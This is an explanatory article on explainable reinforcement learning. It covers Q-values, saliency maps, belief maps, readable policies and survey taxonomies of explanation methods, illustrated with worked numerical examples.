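# Explanations of reinforcement-learning agents compared by the questions they answer and the knowledge they require

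## What does a reader need to know about reinforcement learning and explanation?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error how to act over many steps. Its designers attach a numerical reward to some events, rather than showing it the right answer for each situation, and a learning algorithm adjusts its behaviour so that it collects more reward. Programs built this way have beaten a former world champion at Go and learned to play dozens of Atari video games. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) covers a newer use, the training of language models. In explainable reinforcement learning, researchers try to explain to people why such a system acted as it did.

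### The loop of state, action and reward

The agent is the system that acts, and the environment is everything the agent cannot change at will. A robot's environment includes its own motors and battery. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's standard textbook, describes a loop between the two. At each step, the agent receives a state, which is a description of the current situation, and picks an action. One step later, it receives a reward, which is a single number, and a new state. The loop repeats until the task ends, as a game does, or continues without limit.

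The chapter illustrates this with a robot that collects empty drinks cans in an office. Its state is the charge of its battery, high or low. It can search for cans or wait for someone to bring one, and when the battery is low it can also go home to recharge. Each can earns a reward of 1, recharging earns nothing, and the robot loses 3 if its battery runs flat and someone has to rescue it.

A policy is the rule by which the agent picks an action in each state. The can robot's policy would be short enough to write out in full. In most current systems, the policy is a neural network with thousands or millions of adjustable numbers, and nobody can tell what the rule is by reading them. A policy may also assign probabilities to actions, in which case the agent can act differently in the same situation, and chance is part of the explanation for its choice.

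A reinforcement-learning agent learns to maximize the return, which is the sum of all future rewards. Later rewards usually count for less, because each reward is multiplied by a discount factor γ, a number below 1, once for every step of delay. If γ is 0.95, a reward loses half its weight in about fourteen steps. Only the next reward counts when γ is 0. Discounting keeps the sum finite in tasks that never end and makes the agent prefer earlier rewards.

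The Q-value puts these pieces together. It estimates how much discounted reward will follow if the agent takes a particular action now:

$$Q(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{k} R_{t+k+1} \;\middle|\; S_t = s,\, A_t = a\right]$$

Here *s* is the current state, *a* is the action being evaluated, and *t* is the present step. *R* with its subscript is the reward that arrives *k* + 1 steps later, which the formula multiplies by γ *k* times. The sigma adds up these discounted rewards, and 𝔼 is the expected value, the average over all possible outcomes weighted by their probability. The formula includes the policy, π, because what follows an action depends on how the agent behaves afterwards. For example, a strong opening move has a low Q-value for an agent that will play the middle game badly.

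Outside toy problems, the agent learns an approximation of the Q-value, and that approximation can be wrong. In the doctoral thesis *Explaining the Future Context of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents' Decision-Making*, Towers (2025) describes the one game that the Go program AlphaGo lost to Lee Sedol in 2016. At move 79, AlphaGo estimated its chance of winning at 70 per cent. By move 141 the estimate had fallen below 20 per cent, and AlphaGo resigned. An explanation at move 79 could have reported the 70 per cent estimate accurately and still misled anyone who took it for a forecast.

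Agents also use such estimates differently. The deep Q-network (DQN), the first design to play the Atari games well, takes the action with the highest Q-value. In agents trained with PPO, another common algorithm, a value estimate guides the learning, but a separate policy picks the action. Explaining a PPO agent's value estimate therefore explains its decision only indirectly.

### Why a single action is hard to explain

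A program that labels photographs treats each one separately, so an explanation of the label "cat" can simply point to the whiskers. Dazeley, Vamplew and Cruz (2021), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Broad-XAI*, point out that an agent's current state depends on what it did in the last one, and that the reward that justifies an action may arrive many actions later. Suppose the can robot turns away from a corridor full of cans and drives home. Pointing to the low battery reading identifies the trigger but omits the actual reason for an action that earns zero, which is that the robot avoids needing rescue and can collect cans tomorrow. *What Did You Think Would Happen?* (2020) makes this criticism of the explanation methods of its day, which borrowed their techniques from image classifiers and so showed what in the present situation drives an action, but not what the action should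 achieve. Dazeley and colleagues also note that bystanders often don't know what the agent's goal is.

There is also no single right distance to look ahead. Towers gives the example of a chess move with three good reasons: it captures a rook, it opens the king that the rook was defending to attack, and that attack prepares checkmate. All three are true, and they differ only in how far ahead the speaker looks.

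Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, turn this into a scale that runs from the next action through the sub-goal to the overall goal. In their example, an agent in a small grid world controls a soldier who should protect a villager from skeletons. The soldier steps north (the action) to cross the nearest bridge (the sub-goal) and so protect the villager (the goal). Researchers can easily check an explanation that cites the next action, which they can look up, or the overall goal, which they know because they wrote the reward function that the agent learned from. Gyevnar and Towers know of no objective method for identifying the sub-goal, so someone has to look at the behaviour and label it. An explanation that cites a sub-goal may well be the most useful kind in a long task, but it is also the hardest to prove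 wrong.

One might hope that the Q-value already contains the answer, since it covers the whole future. It does, but in a form that nobody can unpack. Towers, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators*, show this with a drone that can fly up or down. Up leads to a treasure chest worth 4 points on the fifth move. Down leads to four coins worth 1 point each, one on every move from the second to the fifth. With a discount factor of 0.95 the sums are:

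- up: 4 × 0.95⁴ = 3.26
- down: 0.95 + 0.90 + 0.86 + 0.81 = 3.52

The drone flies down. Both routes bring 4 points in total, and the lower one is worth more only because its coins arrive earlier. Someone who sees only the Q-values, 3.26 and 3.52, cannot know this. The values could be the same if the lower route offered slightly more treasure, or if the two routes offered the same treasure at different odds. Towers and colleagues prove that the separate rewards always add up to the Q-value, but the separate rewards cannot be calculated from the Q-value.

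The size of a Q-value can also mislead. In a task without an end, adding 1 to every reward raises every Q-value by 1/(1 − γ), which is 20 for a discount factor of 0.95, but changes none of the agent's choices (the proof is an exercise in the textbook chapter). So the same action can have a Q-value of 3 or 23 without being any better or worse. Only the difference between two actions' Q-values matters to the choice, and even that doesn't show why one is higher. Researchers have tried to explain the difference by describing what the agent is trying to achieve, by describing what will follow from the action, and by generating new material such as altered situations or plain-language text.

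### What counts as an explanation

The field has no agreed definition of explanation. Puiutta and Veith (2020), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, require a method to extract the basis for a decision and present it so that non-experts understand it and can eventually predict what the system will do. Gyevnar and Towers also want an explanation to be able to change what people do, which they call actionability. Together, these requirements give a workable definition of an explanation as an accurate account of what determines the agent's behaviour, in a form that a person can understand and use.

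That definition excludes a printout of every weight in the neural network, which is accurate but useless. It also excludes a story about the agent's motives that is easy to follow but has no connection with how the agent chose. Accuracy about how the agent chose is called faithfulness. *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* (Belle and Papantonis, 2021) calls it fidelity and lists it separately from comprehensibility, which seems right, since neither guarantees the other.

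An explanation's usefulness also needs its own test. Towers describes a 2020 experiment in which Gupta and colleagues gave chess puzzles to 40 strong players, some of them with saliency maps, which mark the parts of the current input that most affect the agent's choice. Players solved 57 per cent of the puzzles without a map, 72 per cent with the researchers' own map and 25 per cent with an older kind. Nobody could have learned by inspecting the maps that the older kind would leave players far worse off than no map. Yet only 14 of the 43 methods papers that Towers surveyed included a test of their explanations on people.

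### One decision or the whole policy, before or after training

A local explanation covers one decision, such as why the soldier just stepped north. A global explanation covers the agent's general behaviour, such as whether the soldier puts villagers before skeletons. Belle and Papantonis warn that a local explanation may not apply to other cases, and that a small change in the input can produce a very different explanation. Global explanations of a neural network usually simplify it, for instance by fitting a small decision tree to its behaviour, and Towers cautions that the tree may make quite different decisions from the network.

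Local and global explanations are not sharply separated. Puiutta and Veith classified three of the methods in their survey as both. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026), which reviews more than 250 papers, adds a particular stretch of behaviour as a third target of explanation, between the single action and the whole policy. Hoffman and colleagues interviewed a range of people who need explanations. *A Scoresheet for Explainable AI* (2025) reports that these people asked for both local and global explanations, and saw merit in global ones that refer to particular cases.

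Explanations also differ in when they are introduced. The usual terms, which *TREX* (2026) still uses, are "intrinsic" for agents simple enough to read by design and "post-hoc" for methods applied to a finished agent. The common assumption that readable agents perform worse holds only in part. Puiutta and Veith report that in a car-racing simulator, a policy written as a readable program drove slower laps than a neural network but steered more smoothly and coped better with unfamiliar tracks.

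Anyone choosing a method needs to know whether it works on the agent they already have. One method from Towers does: it searches recordings of an agent's past play for situations like the present one and shows what happened next. Other methods require a change in training. To show the drone's rewards one by one, Towers and colleagues have to alter the network and train it to predict each reward separately. This training can be short because the new agent starts from an existing one and learns to imitate it. In Towers's tests on Atari games, two million steps were enough to match a standard agent's scores. But the result is a new agent, so if the old one caused an accident, an explanation of the new one is evidence about the accident only to the extent that the two behave alike.

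### Who wants an explanation

Belle and Papantonis distinguish five audiences for explanations, and Towers applies their list to reinforcement learning. These audiences also ask for explanations at different times, as the 2021 paper *Artificial intelligence explainability* points out for regulators, investigators and users.

| Audience | What they want from an explanation | When they typically need it |
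|---|---|---|
| Developer or researcher | The place where a decision went wrong, and ways to improve the agent | Before release, and after a fault |
| Business owner | A broad picture of how the agent behaves and whether it serves the business | Before deployment |
| Risk assessor | Evidence of how robust the agent is and how it might fail | Before approving deployment |
| Regulator | Truthful evidence of reliability, compliance and effects on customers | Before approval; accident investigators need it afterwards |
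| Everyday user | A simple but correct reason, and grounds to trust or contest the decision | At the moment of the decision |

An explanation that suits one purpose can fail for another. Gyevnar and Towers give the example of a debugging tool, which helps a researcher find faulty behaviour but does little to show an end user how far to trust the agent.

One weakness of this list is that it sorts people by job and assumes that their job determines what they know. Suresh, Gomez and colleagues (2021), in *Beyond Expertise and Roles*, object that an auditor may want as much detail as a developer without having the developer's training, and that a doctor and a patient are both "consumers" of a medical system although they need very different explanations from it. They propose describing what people know separately from what they want, and separating knowledge of machine learning from knowledge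 of the system's subject matter.

### Three meanings of "domain knowledge"

That proposal helps clarify the phrase "domain knowledge", which causes a lot of confusion in this literature. When a paper describes a method as needing domain knowledge, the phrase may mean any of three things, two of which concern the reader.

Environment knowledge is what the reader knows about the task, such as the rules of the game, the layout of the road, or the fact that a flat battery means a rescue. Towers measured it by asking survey participants whether they had never played a given Atari game, had tried it once or twice, or understood it well. Technical knowledge is what the reader knows about reinforcement learning. A chess grandmaster may know a great deal about chess but nothing about reinforcement learning. Readers need technical knowledge to see that the drone's 3.52 and 3.26 may correspond to equal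 totals, and environment knowledge to see what a coin or a chest is worth.

The remaining sense, builder's annotation, is the material that the person setting up a method must supply before it can produce any explanation, such as labels, text templates or a diagram of causes. Madumal and colleagues, for instance, drew a causal diagram by hand to explain an agent that plays the strategy game *StarCraft II*. Towers objects to such requirements because annotation takes time and money and can introduce errors and biases. He presents two of his own video methods as free of domain knowledge, by which he means that they need no builder's annotation. The methods still require an environment that people can understand by looking at it, and a viewer who has never seen the game has to work out what the video shows.

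Annotations can sometimes reduce how much the reader has to work out. In a third method, Towers watches examples of each recurring skill in the agent's play, writes a short description of the skill, and adds the text to the video, so a newcomer no longer has to guess what the agent is doing. The newcomer then depends on the description being right, and a new game needs new descriptions.

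## Which kinds of explanation are there, and which question does each answer?

Someone who watches an agent may want to know what it is trying to do, what will happen next, or what would have made it act differently. Each question calls for different information, so it helps to sort explanations by the question they answer. Much of the recent work fits into three kinds:

| Kind | Question | Typical explanation |
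|---|---|---|
| Intended-behaviour | What is it trying to do? | The goal or future states that the choice aims at |
| Future-outcome | What will happen, and when? | The rewards, events or later moves that should follow the action |
| Generative | What would have to change? | An altered situation in which the agent acts differently |
| Generative | Can you tell me in plain words? | Newly written text about the decision |

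Generative explanations are named after the generative model they use, a program that produces new images, text or other data. The division into three kinds is provisional, and researchers who have surveyed the field name and divide explanations differently.

### One decision explained in each way

Suppose an agent can go left or right, and count the move it makes now as step 0. Left brings it to a coin worth 9 at step 1. Right brings it to a coin worth 10 at step 2. There is nothing else to collect. With a discount factor of 0.9, the Q-values are:

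- Left: 0.9 × 9 = 8.1
- Right: 0.9² × 10 = 8.1

They are equal, and the programmer has set the agent to go right when there is a tie. So it goes right.

An intended-behaviour explanation could show how often the agent expects to visit each place, with later visits counting for less. *What Did You Think Would Happen?* takes this approach, defining an explanation as the outcome an agent is trying to achieve. For Right, the discounted number of visits is 0.81 at the right coin and 0 at the left one. For Left, it is 0.9 at the left coin and 0 at the right one. A reader can see which coin the agent is heading for, and multiplying the visits by the coin's worth recovers the Q-value. However, the 0.81 doesn't separate delay from uncertainty, since it could mean a certain visit at step 2 or a 90 per cent chance of a visit at step 1.

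A future-outcome explanation lists the rewards the agent should receive at steps 0, 1 and 2, which are (0, 9, 0) for Left and (0, 0, 10) for Right. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* (2025) presents expected outcomes this way for each step up to a fixed horizon, and covers events as well as rewards. The reward sequences of Towers and colleagues include discounting, so they would be (0, 8.1, 0) and (0, 0, 8.1). Undiscounted sequences show what each coin is worth, but discounting is needed to show how much each coin counts in the decision and that Left and Right are tied.

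To show what would have to change, a program could generate a copy of the scene with the left coin one step nearer. The agent would then collect 9 at step 0, with no discount, and go left. This explanation is correct, but any increase in the left coin's worth would also have been enough. At 9.01, for example, Left is worth 8.109, which is more than Right. A reader who saw only the generated scene could easily conclude that the coin had to be a whole step nearer.

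Finally, a language model might write, "The agent went right because the coin there is worth more." The coin is worth more, but that isn't why the agent went right, since it would have gone left with the same coins and the opposite rule for ties. A faithful explanation would have to say that both routes were worth the same to the agent and that it goes right in a tie. The visits, the reward sequences and the altered scene are all accurate, but they also omit the rule that decided the choice.

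### How surveys divide the field

Milani, Topin and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, sorted 49 papers by the part of the agent that each one explains. Feature-importance explanations identify what in the current situation led to a single action. Policy-level explanations summarise long-term behaviour. A category called "learning process and MDP" covers the influence of training, of the environment's dynamics and of the reward. (MDP stands for Markov decision process, the formal name for the loop of states, actions and rewards.)

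This scheme groups explanations differently from the three kinds. Milani and colleagues put explanations by intended outcome in the learning-process category, along with methods that split a Q-value into types of reward. They put counterfactual states and written explanations under feature importance, with saliency maps. This fits their criterion, since a counterfactual state and a saliency map both concern features of the present situation. The scheme is less convenient for someone who wants to know what will happen next, because the explanations that answer this question are in the same category as papers on which training examples shaped the agent.

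Saulières notes that researchers have not agreed on any taxonomy, and classifies each method by what it explains and how. A method may explain the policy, a stretch of behaviour or a single action. The "how" is the technique, including whether the policy is readable by design. Separating the two makes it easier to compare different techniques for explaining the same thing.

Surveys can classify even a simple method differently. A decision tree is a policy that chooses an action through a series of yes-or-no tests. Milani and colleagues classify it under feature importance, because the tests show which features led to the action. Saulières classifies it under the policy, on the grounds that the readable tree is the main result and the explanation of any one action is derived from it. Both choices are defensible, but a reader who looks up "policy explanations" in the two surveys will find different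 papers.

Bekkemoen (2023), in *Explainable reinforcement learning (XRL)*, reviewed 189 studies and connected them to six questions that people ask:

- How does the agent work overall?
- What has it done, or what will it do?
- Why did it take this action?
- Why did it not take another one?
- What would it do in some other situation?
- How can I get it to take a certain action from here?

The question alone does not always distinguish one kind of explanation from another. "The agent saw a coin on the right" and "the agent will collect 10 points at step 2" both answer "why did it go right?", but only the second describes a consequence. Bekkemoen therefore also records whether a method explains short-term and long-term consequences, and whether it uses the environment's dynamics and rewards.

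This list comes closest to the working division. "What will happen, and when?" resembles the question about what the agent will do, and "what would have to change?" resembles the one about how to get a certain action. "Can you tell me in plain words?" has no counterpart among the six questions in that division. It specifies the form of the answer but not its subject.

Researchers use the word "counterfactual" for different questions. Bekkemoen applies it both to asking what the agent would do in another situation and to asking how to get a certain action. Dazeley and colleagues use it for asking what earlier behaviour would have led the agent to choose differently. *TalkToAgent* (2025) divides the field into feature importance, expected outcomes, counterfactuals and policy-level explanations, and it separates counterfactuals by whether the action, the behaviour or the policy changes. The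 term "counterfactual state" applies only when the situation changes, as it does in the two-coin example.

Rachum, Amitai and colleagues (2026), in *BXRL*, pooled the categories of three surveys, including the one by Saulières and a later version of the one by Milani and colleagues. They arrived at five things that a method can explain:

| What the method explains | Example of a question | Papers in the surveys |
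|---|---|---|
| Policy | How does the agent decide in general? | 192 |
| Action | Why did it do this at this step? | 105 |
| Learning | Why did training lead to this policy? | 17 |
| Trajectory | Which steps decided how this episode went? | 11 |
| Objective | What are the agent's goals? | 3 |

The count of only three papers on goals doesn't show that almost nobody works on the question "what is it trying to do?", because it partly reflects how the surveys classify papers. Only one of the three surveys has a category for objectives, and Milani and colleagues put intended outcomes under another heading.

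### Where the three kinds overlap

*Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs* (2026) proposes a benchmark based on repairing faulty agents and distinguishes explanation methods by the questions they answer, the information they use and the form of the answer. The working division mixes these criteria. "Intended-behaviour" and "future-outcome" describe what an explanation is about, while "generative" describes how it was produced. An explanation can therefore belong to two kinds at once. For example, a generative model's video of the agent's next ten seconds is both a future-outcome and a generative explanation. So is the summary of the agent's expected rewards that a language model writes in Towers's method.

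One could remove the overlap by sorting generated explanations by what they are about. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025) does this, following Milani and colleagues. It puts written rationales for an action under feature importance, and its own method, which uses a world model (a learned simulator of the environment), under learning process and MDP. This sorting separates explanations that can go wrong in the same way. A generated scene may be impossible in the actual environment, and a generated sentence may give a reason that had no part in the decision. Milani and colleagues warn that some systems, which learn to write explanations from examples supplied by people, can produce text that makes people trust the agent more even though it has no basis in how the agent decided. Readers have to check for such errors whether the text is about goals, rewards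 or features, which seems a good enough reason to keep a generative kind despite the overlap.

Explanations about aims can also be hard to distinguish from explanations about outcomes. In the two-coin example, both concern the right coin. But if that coin disappears just before the agent arrives, "it was trying to reach the right coin" is still true, while "it will collect 10 points at step 2" has turned out false.

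Even then, (0, 0, 10) may have been an accurate report of what the agent expected. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025) separates behaviour, outcomes and predictions. An outcome is a measurable consequence of the agent's behaviour, and a prediction is an estimate of an outcome. AlphaGo's 70 per cent at move 79 was a prediction, and the outcome was a loss. Future-outcome explanations can use either, so anyone who uses one needs to know which it contains. The recordings of similar situations that Towers replays show what happened on earlier occasions. The reward sequences in the same thesis come from the agent's own network, so they show what it predicts.

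### How saliency maps work

Saliency maps answer the question "what in the present situation mattered to the choice?", so they do not fit any of the three kinds.

Grad-CAM, which came from image classification, starts from a layer of the neural network that detects visual patterns. It calculates how strongly each pattern affects one of the network's outputs, such as the Q-value of an action, and colours the image accordingly. It is fast because it takes a single backward pass through the network. Towers points out that the choice of layer strongly affects the picture, so two people can get different maps for the same agent and screen.

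The other common technique needs no access to the inside of the network. Greydanus and colleagues introduced it for reinforcement learning in 2018. Their program blurs a small patch of the image, checks how much the agent's outputs change, and repeats this across the whole image. The score of a patch is

$$S_{i,j} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{a}\big(Q(s,a) - Q(s'_{i,j},a)\big)^2$$

where *s* is the original image and *s′* is the same image with a blur around the point (*i*, *j*). The method is slower than Grad-CAM because the network has to process a new image for every patch.

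Because the sum runs over all actions, the map may not show which object the agent went for. Suppose that blurring a coin hides it completely, so that the agent values the route to it at 0. Hiding the left coin lowers the value of Left from 8.1 to 0 and leaves the value of Right unchanged. Hiding the right coin does the reverse. Both coins get a score of ½ × 8.1², or about 32.8, so the map marks them equally.

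Gupta and colleagues designed SARFA (Specific and Relevant Feature Attribution) to fix this. It is the map that helped the chess players in their 2020 experiment. It first converts the Q-values into shares that add up to 1, using a standard function called softmax:

$$p(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{Q(s,a)}}{\sum_{b} e^{Q(s,b)}}$$

It then measures two things for each patch. One is Δ*p*, the amount by which the chosen action's share falls when the patch disappears. The other is *D*, a measure of how much the remaining actions' shares shift among themselves (their KL divergence). A large *D* means that the patch matters to comparisons between actions the agent didn't take, which is a reason to ignore it. SARFA combines the two like this:

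$$S = \frac{2K\,\Delta p}{K+\Delta p}, \qquad K = \frac{1}{1+D}$$

The score is high only if Δ*p* and *K* are both high. In the two-coin example, Right starts with a share of 0.5. Removing the right coin lowers that share to about 0.0003, so Δ*p* is almost 0.5. There is only one other action, so nothing can shift among the other actions and *K* is 1. The right coin's score is therefore about 0.67. Removing the left coin raises the share of Right, so the left coin gets no credit for the choice.

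SARFA therefore highlights the coin that the agent went for. The map does not show that this coin is worth 10, that it is two steps away or that the other coin was just as attractive. Marking only the right-hand coin suggests that the agent preferred it, although the two were tied.

People tend to fill such gaps with their own explanations. Milani and colleagues found that most claims based on saliency maps in the papers they surveyed were explanations that researchers either came up with after seeing the map or already had in mind and checked against it. They consider the maps insufficient for explaining reinforcement learning because the conclusions people draw from them are so subjective. The maps also do poorly at showing an agent's goal, which they were not designed to do. In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2025),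 people shown SARFA maps correctly identified which of four goals an agent was pursuing 22.5 per cent of the time, compared with the 25 per cent expected from guessing.

### Policies that people can read

Readable policies also fall outside the division. *Critic-Driven Voronoi-Quantization for Distilling Deep RL Policies to Explainable Models* (2026) describes the simplest case, an agent that stores its Q-values in a small table, where a user can look up why it prefers one action to another. For the agent with the two coins, the table would read "Left 8.1, Right 8.1", with a note that ties go to the right. The table and note give the complete policy, including the tie-breaking rule that the other explanations left out.

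A readable policy is faithful by construction, because the policy itself makes the decisions. But as Bekkemoen explains, a policy needs only the current state to pick an action, so inspecting it reveals nothing about consequences. One study in Bekkemoen's review trained a controller for a cart that has to climb out of a valley. One of the controller's rules amounts to "if the cart is on the right slope and moving fast to the right, accelerate to the right". The rule is clear, but it doesn't show whether or when the cart will reach the top.

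The other limit on readable agents is size. Decision trees can grow too deep to follow, and Bekkemoen notes that researchers had tested the readable agents in the review only on tasks with a few meaningful inputs, not on raw images. For larger tasks, researchers often train a readable copy of a neural network instead.

These omissions are substantial. Saulières lists 88 works on interpretable policies; 54 train a readable policy directly and 34 build a readable copy. The three kinds also omit the question of which training experiences shaped the agent. They suit someone who faces an opaque agent and wants to look ahead or explore alternatives. Someone who can choose a simpler agent should consider doing that first.

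### Recurring behaviour as something to explain

Most of the methods above explain either a single decision or the policy as a whole. Rachum and colleagues argue that many failures in practice fall between the two. One of their examples is a group of warehouse robots that "played chicken", racing towards each other and swerving at the last moment. Three robots in that warehouse collided and started a large fire. An explanation of the collision might focus too much on the circumstances of that day, while an explanation of the entire policy would also cover stacking boxes and scanning barcodes, which the robots may do very well.

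The clearest example is a music service that plays the same song for 10 per cent of requests. The song is a reasonable choice each time, so only the pattern needs explaining.

They define a behaviour measure as any function *m* that takes a policy and returns a number, with a higher number meaning that the policy shows the behaviour more strongly. For a self-driving car that follows others too closely, they suggest

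$$m(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{o \sim \mathcal{D}_{\text{close}}}\big[\,1 - \pi(\text{slower} \mid o)\,\big]$$

Here 𝒟 is a fixed set of situations in which another car is close ahead, and π(slower | *o*) is the probability that the agent slows down in situation *o*. The measure is 0 if the agent always slows down and 1 if it never does. Asking why the car tailgates then means asking why this measure is high.

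The agent with the two coins shows this sort of behaviour. Across many situations in which both routes have equal Q-values, its probability of going right minus its probability of going left is 1, the strongest possible preference. An engineer who saw one trip to the right-hand coin would not be suspicious, but seeing a hundred would lead them to the rule for ties.

The measure depends only on the probabilities of actions, not on what the actions lead to. A "collision" measure, for example, counts actions that tend to precede crashes and does not count the crashes. As a result, nobody has to run the agent in its environment each time to calculate the number. It also becomes possible to work out how small changes to the neural network would raise or lower it. Rachum and colleagues describe how three existing methods could make use of this:

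- Data attribution would find the training experiences that pushed the measure up or down, though only within the current round of training.
- A method based on Shapley values, a way of dividing credit among contributors, would estimate how much each observed feature adds to the measure. The exact calculation is practical for about 20 features at most.
- A method called COUNTERPOL would search for the smallest change to the policy that brings the measure down to a chosen level.

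They have not implemented any of the three, but they built a driving simulator, HighJax, and trained an agent in it that was rewarded for speed and for keeping to the right, and penalised for collisions. Over the first 4 million steps, the agent learned to slow down and stay in the right-hand lane, and its survival rate rose from 0.04 to 0.85. After that, it learned to drive faster and crashed more often, because the extra reward for speed outweighed the penalties. To measure this, they picked six scenes by hand in which the agent's action led to a crash within two steps. They had already explained the extra crashes from the reward function, so the example shows that a behaviour can be measured, but not yet that the measurement helps anyone find a cause.

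Behaviour can also be explained, and the same questions apply to it. For example, one can ask what an agent gains by tailgating, what tends to happen afterwards, and what would have to change for the agent to stop tailgating. COUNTERPOL would address the last question.

Choosing the situations is the hard part, and it is another form of builder's annotation. Rachum and colleagues give the example of overtaking, where a measure that uses scenes with the other car 20 metres ahead gives a low score to a policy that pulls out at 10 metres, even though that policy overtakes just as often. Overtaking also takes several actions in a row, so a measure based on a single lane change misses the rest. They expect that more elaborate measures can solve these problems, but leave open whether explanations of behaviour would help people understand an agent better.

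## What is the agent trying to achieve?

The psychologist Bertram Malle estimated that about 70 per cent of everyday explanations of people's actions refer to what the person was trying to do. Yau, Russell and Hadfield cite his figure in *What Did You Think Would Happen?* as a reason to explain agents in the same way. But a trained agent usually contains no explicit list of goals. Someone who wants to know its aims can keep extra records while it learns, watch it and test guesses about its goals, or work out the causal chain from its actions to its rewards.

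### How a belief map records what a Q-value is based on

The method of Yau and colleagues keeps extra records called belief maps, written H. Every action in every state has its own map, with an entry for each combination of state and action in the task. The discounted visits in the two-coin example, 0.81 and 0.9, were entries in one of these maps.

The map grows alongside the Q-values. In Q-learning, a standard algorithm, the agent corrects its estimate after every step:

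$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\big(r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\big)$$

Here *r* is the reward it has just received and *s′* is the state it has reached. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how far one experience moves the estimate. The belief map gets a matching correction at the same moment:

$$H(s,a) \leftarrow H(s,a) + \alpha\big(\mathbf{1}_{s,a} + \gamma H(s',a^{*}) - H(s,a)\big)$$

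The map **1** replaces the reward. It has a 1 at the present state and action and 0 everywhere else, so it counts the visit. The action *a*\* is the one with the highest Q-value in the next state.

Suppose a robot has to cross a hall and then go through a door, which earns a reward of 10. Let γ be 0.9 and α be 0.5, with all values starting at zero. On the first run, the Q-value of crossing the hall stays at 0 because the door's Q-value is still 0 when the hall's is updated. The door's Q-value then rises to 5, and its belief map records half a visit to the door. On the second run, the hall's Q-value becomes 0.5 × 0.9 × 5 = 2.25, and its belief map records 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.225 visits to the door. Multiplying those visits by the reward of 10 gives 2.25, the same as the hall's Q-value. After long training, the hall's figures settle at 0.9 visits to the door and a Q-value of 9.

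Yau and colleagues prove that this always works. If R is the map of rewards, then at every stage of training

$$Q(s,a) = \sum_{x,b} H(s,a)[x,b]\; R(x,b)$$

where *x* and *b* run over all states and actions. The proof is by induction. Both tables start at zero, so they agree at the outset. Each update then mixes old and new values in the same proportions in both tables, and multiplying by the rewards preserves the mixture. So the map is guaranteed to account for the whole Q-value, even when the agent is half-trained and the Q-value is wrong.

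The guarantee requires that the reward depend only on the state and the action, and that both tables start at zero. Neural networks start from random numbers, so the proof fails at its first step for a deep Q-network, although a second network can still learn an approximate map. Size is also an obstacle. The taxi game that Yau and colleagues used has 500 states and 6 actions, which makes 3,000 Q-values but 9 million entries in a full set of belief maps. They suggest, but did not build, a version that records visits to concepts instead of states, so that a chess program's move might be explained by the pinned knight it will lead to.

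### What the maps showed in three small games

In simplified blackjack, the agent can only take another card (hit) or stop (stick). When it holds 10 and the dealer shows 7, the map for hitting is faint at low totals and peaks at 20. The agent expects to keep taking cards until its total is high, and 20 is a common result because every picture card counts as 10.

A second blackjack agent, which had learned from a small, fixed set of recorded hands, played badly. Its map shows that, with a hand of 7 against a dealer's 5, it gives more weight to eventually going bust after a hit than a well-trained agent does, even though no single card can take that hand over 21. As a result, it sticks too early. Simulating the agent with a proper deck doesn't reveal this excess weight, because the simulation shows only what the agent will do and how the cards will actually fall.

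The maps and simulations also differed in cart-pole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart. Simulations from the same starting point always produce the same future, but the belief map spreads over many possible futures. Yau and colleagues attribute this to the agent observing positions and speeds only in broad bands, so it can't distinguish some situations that develop differently.

In the taxi game, a car picks up a passenger and drives to a destination. Early in the trip, the maps overlay several routes, including both the outward and the return journey. As the trip goes on, the routes narrow to a single shortest path. Anyone who knows the game can follow these maps without knowing what a Q-value is.

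"Belief map" is a better name than "intention map" would be, because the map shows what the agent expects to happen, including outcomes it isn't trying to bring about. The blackjack agent, for example, expects to go bust some of the time. To find out what the agent is trying to achieve, a reader also needs the reward map, which shows which of the expected visits carry a reward.

### Can anyone recover intentions from Q-values alone?

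Yau and colleagues also argue that such explanations cannot be produced after training if the agent was trained in the ordinary way. Their proof uses a short chain of states without discounting. From the starting state, the agent can go up or down, and neither move earns a reward. In the upper state, the first of two actions earns 2 and the second earns 1. In the lower state, the first earns 1 and the second earns 2. The best total is therefore 2 by either route, so someone who knows only that the starting state is worth 2 cannot tell which route the agent expects to take.

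The problem also arises in the taxi game, where the belief maps for the best and second-best actions showed two different routes that were equally good. The argument also rules out the shortcut of training a program to predict an agent's future from the behaviour of earlier agents with similar Q-values.

However, the proof is narrower than the claim. It shows that a value alone doesn't determine the agent's future, but an investigator often has more information. If she knows the layout of the chain, the Q-values in every state and the rule for breaking ties, she can follow the agent step by step. The proof doesn't rule out simulating a known policy, as Yau and colleagues do for comparison.

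Simulating an agent doesn't reveal the experience behind its value estimates. Suppose a gamble pays 10 half the time and nothing otherwise, so its expected value is 5, but two agents both value it at 2 and prefer a safe 3. During training, one agent received the 10 in only one of every five tries, while the other played a faulty version of the game that always paid 2. In simulation, both agents refuse the gamble. Belief maps would show that the first agent underestimates the odds and the second never encountered the prize, and a developer would fix these two problems differently.

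The obstacle is missing information, so an engineer who had logged every training step in order could replay the updates later and compute H. Few people keep such logs, so belief maps are a tool for those who are still training an agent. The same is true of the networks that Towers and colleagues retrain to expose expected rewards.

### Testing guesses about goals by watching the agent

An outsider may have neither the training log nor the reward function. *Intention-aware policy graphs* (Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues, 2024) starts only from recordings of the agent's behaviour. Its test case is Overcooked, a game in which two agents make onion soup together. They have to put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, collect it with a dish and deliver it.

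First, someone chooses a few facts that describe each situation in terms a person understands, such as what the agent is holding and whether the soup is ready. A program then goes through the recordings (1,500 episodes of up to 400 steps) and counts how often each action follows each situation and how often each new situation comes next. The result is a policy graph, a network of situations joined by arrows labelled with probabilities.

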